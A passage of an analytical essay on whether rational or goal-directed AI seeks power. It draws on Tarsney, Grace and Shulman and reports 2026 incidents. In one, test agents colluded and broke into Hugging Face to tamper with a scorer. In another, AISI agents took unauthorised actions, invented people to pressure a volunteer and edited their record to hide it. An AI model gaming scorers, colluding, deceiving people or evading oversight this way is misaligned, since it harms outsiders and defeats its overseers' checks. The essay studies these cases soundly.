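|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

He proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what a random agent will choose. We can predict much better what a machine will choose if it has a good chance of nearly absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most maximisers would want such power, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up too much to pursue it. We can infer much less in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and give up things like a quiet life.

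A machine can also gain power without people losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all willing to accept any topping one of them suggests. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody is worse off. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

For these results, Tarsney assumes that the machine is a maximiser, which is what Omohundro's convergence argument is supposed to show. Tarsney says he is sceptical that optimisation will make it one. He also doesn't claim that developers will produce anything like random goals. A company that trains its models to avoid seizing power isn't choosing their goals at random, although its training may fail.

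### Rational machines with modest or friendly goals

A maximiser can be harmless if its goals are easy to satisfy. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that a utility function might be satiable, or might concern only the near future. The machine described earlier, whose only goal was to win this afternoon's chess game using only the board, could be as rational as any agent and still have no use for other resources.

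Friendly goals would be better still, because a more rational machine would then be better at helping. The usual reply is that goals have to be exactly right. Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, because a machine given all of them except our dislike of boredom might build a future that repeats one perfect moment for ever. Grace answers that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks terrible, yet programs that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A system that learns from many examples is more likely to get every value slightly wrong than to omit one entirely, as somebody writing them down from memory might.

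A machine whose values are slightly wrong may be good enough. People's values differ, and Grace points out that leaving the future to a machine whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to some other human. Incentives make a wider range of values safe. Most people with bad intentions behave tolerably most of the time because it is in their interest, though Grace expects incentives to work less well on more capable machines, which fits Shulman's analysis.

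Grace partly acknowledges a weakness in her comparison with faces. Anyone can see whether a generated face has a nose, but a system that understood it was in training could imitate the values its developers wanted while having quite different ones, and the developers might not find out until it had a chance to act. She thinks learned values will probably be close to ours if developers can avoid creating such a system. Researchers would have to measure how close those values need to be and how close training gets them, because proving that the machine is rational would settle neither question.

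### Machines that pursue goals without maximising

Krueger, who named the convergent rationality thesis, thought that a system need not be very rational to be an existential risk. If he is right, people could be in danger even if the thesis is false.

Grace calls systems that push towards a goal without being utility maximisers *pseudo-agents*. She thinks every physical agent is one, because exact maximisation takes too much computing. They range from a thermostat, to a program that opens and closes windows to keep a room at 68 degrees, to a system that buys research and builds a mining empire for the same purpose. Humans may not be very far along this range, but she finds them close enough to maximisers "to be alarming".

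She mostly sees pseudo-agents as a reason for hope. A household robot could consist of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for a strange new way to do it, and nothing in it would push it to become more coherent. Similarly, a program might make forecasts and strategic plans like somebody trying to make Walmart profitable, but never consider manipulating everyone's brains.

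If maximisers do damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers may prefer less single-minded systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. Grace adds that the market will probably still supply more agency than is good for society, because some of the damage falls on people who aren't customers.

But hurting people takes much less than a mining empire. If a company's board decides by majority vote, its preferences can be circular, and the company's managers may contradict one another. The company can still pollute a river for decades because polluting is cheaper than cleaning up. To do this, it needs only a fairly steady tendency to cut costs, enough money and engineering to act on it, and nobody able to stop it. Companies also illustrate Grace's hopeful point, since most pursue profit without trying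 to take over the world, and laws and rivals restrain them.

In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei doubted that advanced AI would single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal. He expected its psychology to be messier, but he didn't conclude that it would be safe.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Incidents in the summer of 2026 provide some evidence about how systems like this do harm. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and a record of the agents' messages. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

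OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a set of computer security exercises. An estimated 30–40% of the exercises could not be solved by the permitted method. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack.

Their aim was small. Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the exercises, but they believed an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. Greenblatt (2026) reports, in a short summary with the same title, that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Others hoped to find solutions to particular exercises, or to gain access that the whole group could use.

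As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read those records. The agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

This looks like the behavior of Omohundro's chess robot. A harmless-sounding goal, passing a test, led to a break-in because the break-in seemed useful. Shulman's inequality suggests why the break-in was tempting. An agent that can't solve its exercise honestly scores nothing if it obeys the rules. If being caught cheating leaves it no worse off, $C$ equals $L$, and cheating is worthwhile however small the chance of success. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of its agents no reward for cooperating.

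The agents fit the ideal less well in other respects. A perfectly rational agent can be misinformed, so their false belief about the scorer is consistent with the ideal. But some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others, which a maximiser of its own score wouldn't do unless it had nothing left to lose. Wijk and colleagues attribute the decision to join partly to a general inclination to help "peers", and one researcher said that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents' written reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They seem to have had several motives that nobody had reconciled, but they still carried out a complicated attack over several days.

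The investigation had serious limits. The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company set the scope and could remove confidential information. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model accounted for about 5% of the activity they were investigating. Nearly all the rest came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the incident doesn't show how ordinary products behave. The investigators also didn't examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

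### Ten runs out of 122

In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident of its own. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took actions against real people or organisations that nobody had authorised. AISI counted 19 such actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
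|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer whose approval it needed. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm from any of the actions, and thinks the agents were trying to complete the challenge. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and nobody had told them not to deceive people. It is unclear how far the agents believed any of this was real.

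The rate for Mythos 5, about one run in five, is therefore not an estimate of how often it would misbehave in ordinary use. The runs also differed, because AISI was comparing two versions of the challenge and a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Some agents also found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Still, agents sometimes overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

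Suppose a model did something harmful in one of every five truly identical runs. A maximiser with one fixed utility function should choose the same plan whenever it has the same information. Its choice might vary if two plans were exactly tied, or if a chance event early in one run revealed an opportunity that it missed in the others. Apart from such cases, the variation would be evidence that the model had no single stable ranking of its options.

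But a model that is inconsistent between runs can still be persistent within one, and do harm. The agent in AISI's worst case kept to its plan. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look innocent and considered starting again under a new name. If we count every run without an unauthorised action as a success, Mythos 5 succeeded in 79% of its runs, so the measure in the "Hot Mess" study would class 79% of its error as incoherence. That figure wouldn't measure how much damage the other 21% of runs could do.

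Inconsistency is also poor protection when an agent is run many times. If the agent does something disastrous once in 1,000 runs, 30,000 runs will produce about 30 disasters. Testers who run it 100 times have only about a 10% chance of seeing one.

Scattered behaviour does make a disaster less likely if the disaster requires several agents to misbehave together. If each of three agents independently misbehaves one time in ten, all three will misbehave together only one time in 1,000. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't independent, because each agent's messages changed what the others did. One agent's unusual idea spread, and more than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board during the attack quickly joined in.

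### Persuading people and exploiting them

Omohundro also described how a more consistent machine could harm people by exploiting their inconsistencies. The best recent evidence that machines can influence people comes from experiments on persuasion, which don't test this kind of exploitation.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, people rated a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader, and rated it again. The figures below, pooled from those three experiments, show how much further human persuaders moved people's ratings than a non-political chat did, and how much further still AI systems moved them.

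| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped to choose the topics, and the researchers paid them to prepare. When 43 of them came back after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they still lost by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21p, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7p.

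The AI seems to have won by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell when a claim was false.

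None of this required the listeners to have inconsistent preferences. A money pump exploits the preferences someone already has, without anyone telling her anything false, whereas a persuader changes what she believes or wants. Even a perfectly coherent person can be persuaded, because she should change her mind when she gets new evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that she starts at 50% and treats every claim she hears as weak, independent evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.1. Twelve claims would take her to 76%, and 37 would take her to 97%. If a program had picked only claims that supported one side, or had made some up, she would be too confident. Her mistake would be trusting the program, and her beliefs could still obey the laws of probability throughout.

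The persuader needn't be coherent either. A program that argued for a tax in one conversation and against it in the next could succeed both times. Successful persuasion also isn't always harmful, since somebody who gives an extra 21p to charity may be glad she did.

The effects also faded. The researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again after a median of ten months. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. The participants had volunteered for online studies and were talking to strangers, so people who would avoid such conversations may react differently.

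Short-lived persuasion could still matter if it leads to an irreversible decision. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a machine with goals unlike ours might influence the people meant to check it. In Shulman's terms, persuasiveness would raise the machine's chance of winning a conflict, because it might talk someone into granting it access that it couldn't take by force. Training the checkers to have consistent preferences would do little to stop this. Independently verifying the machine's claims, and requiring a second person's approval before acting on them, would protect the checkers better.
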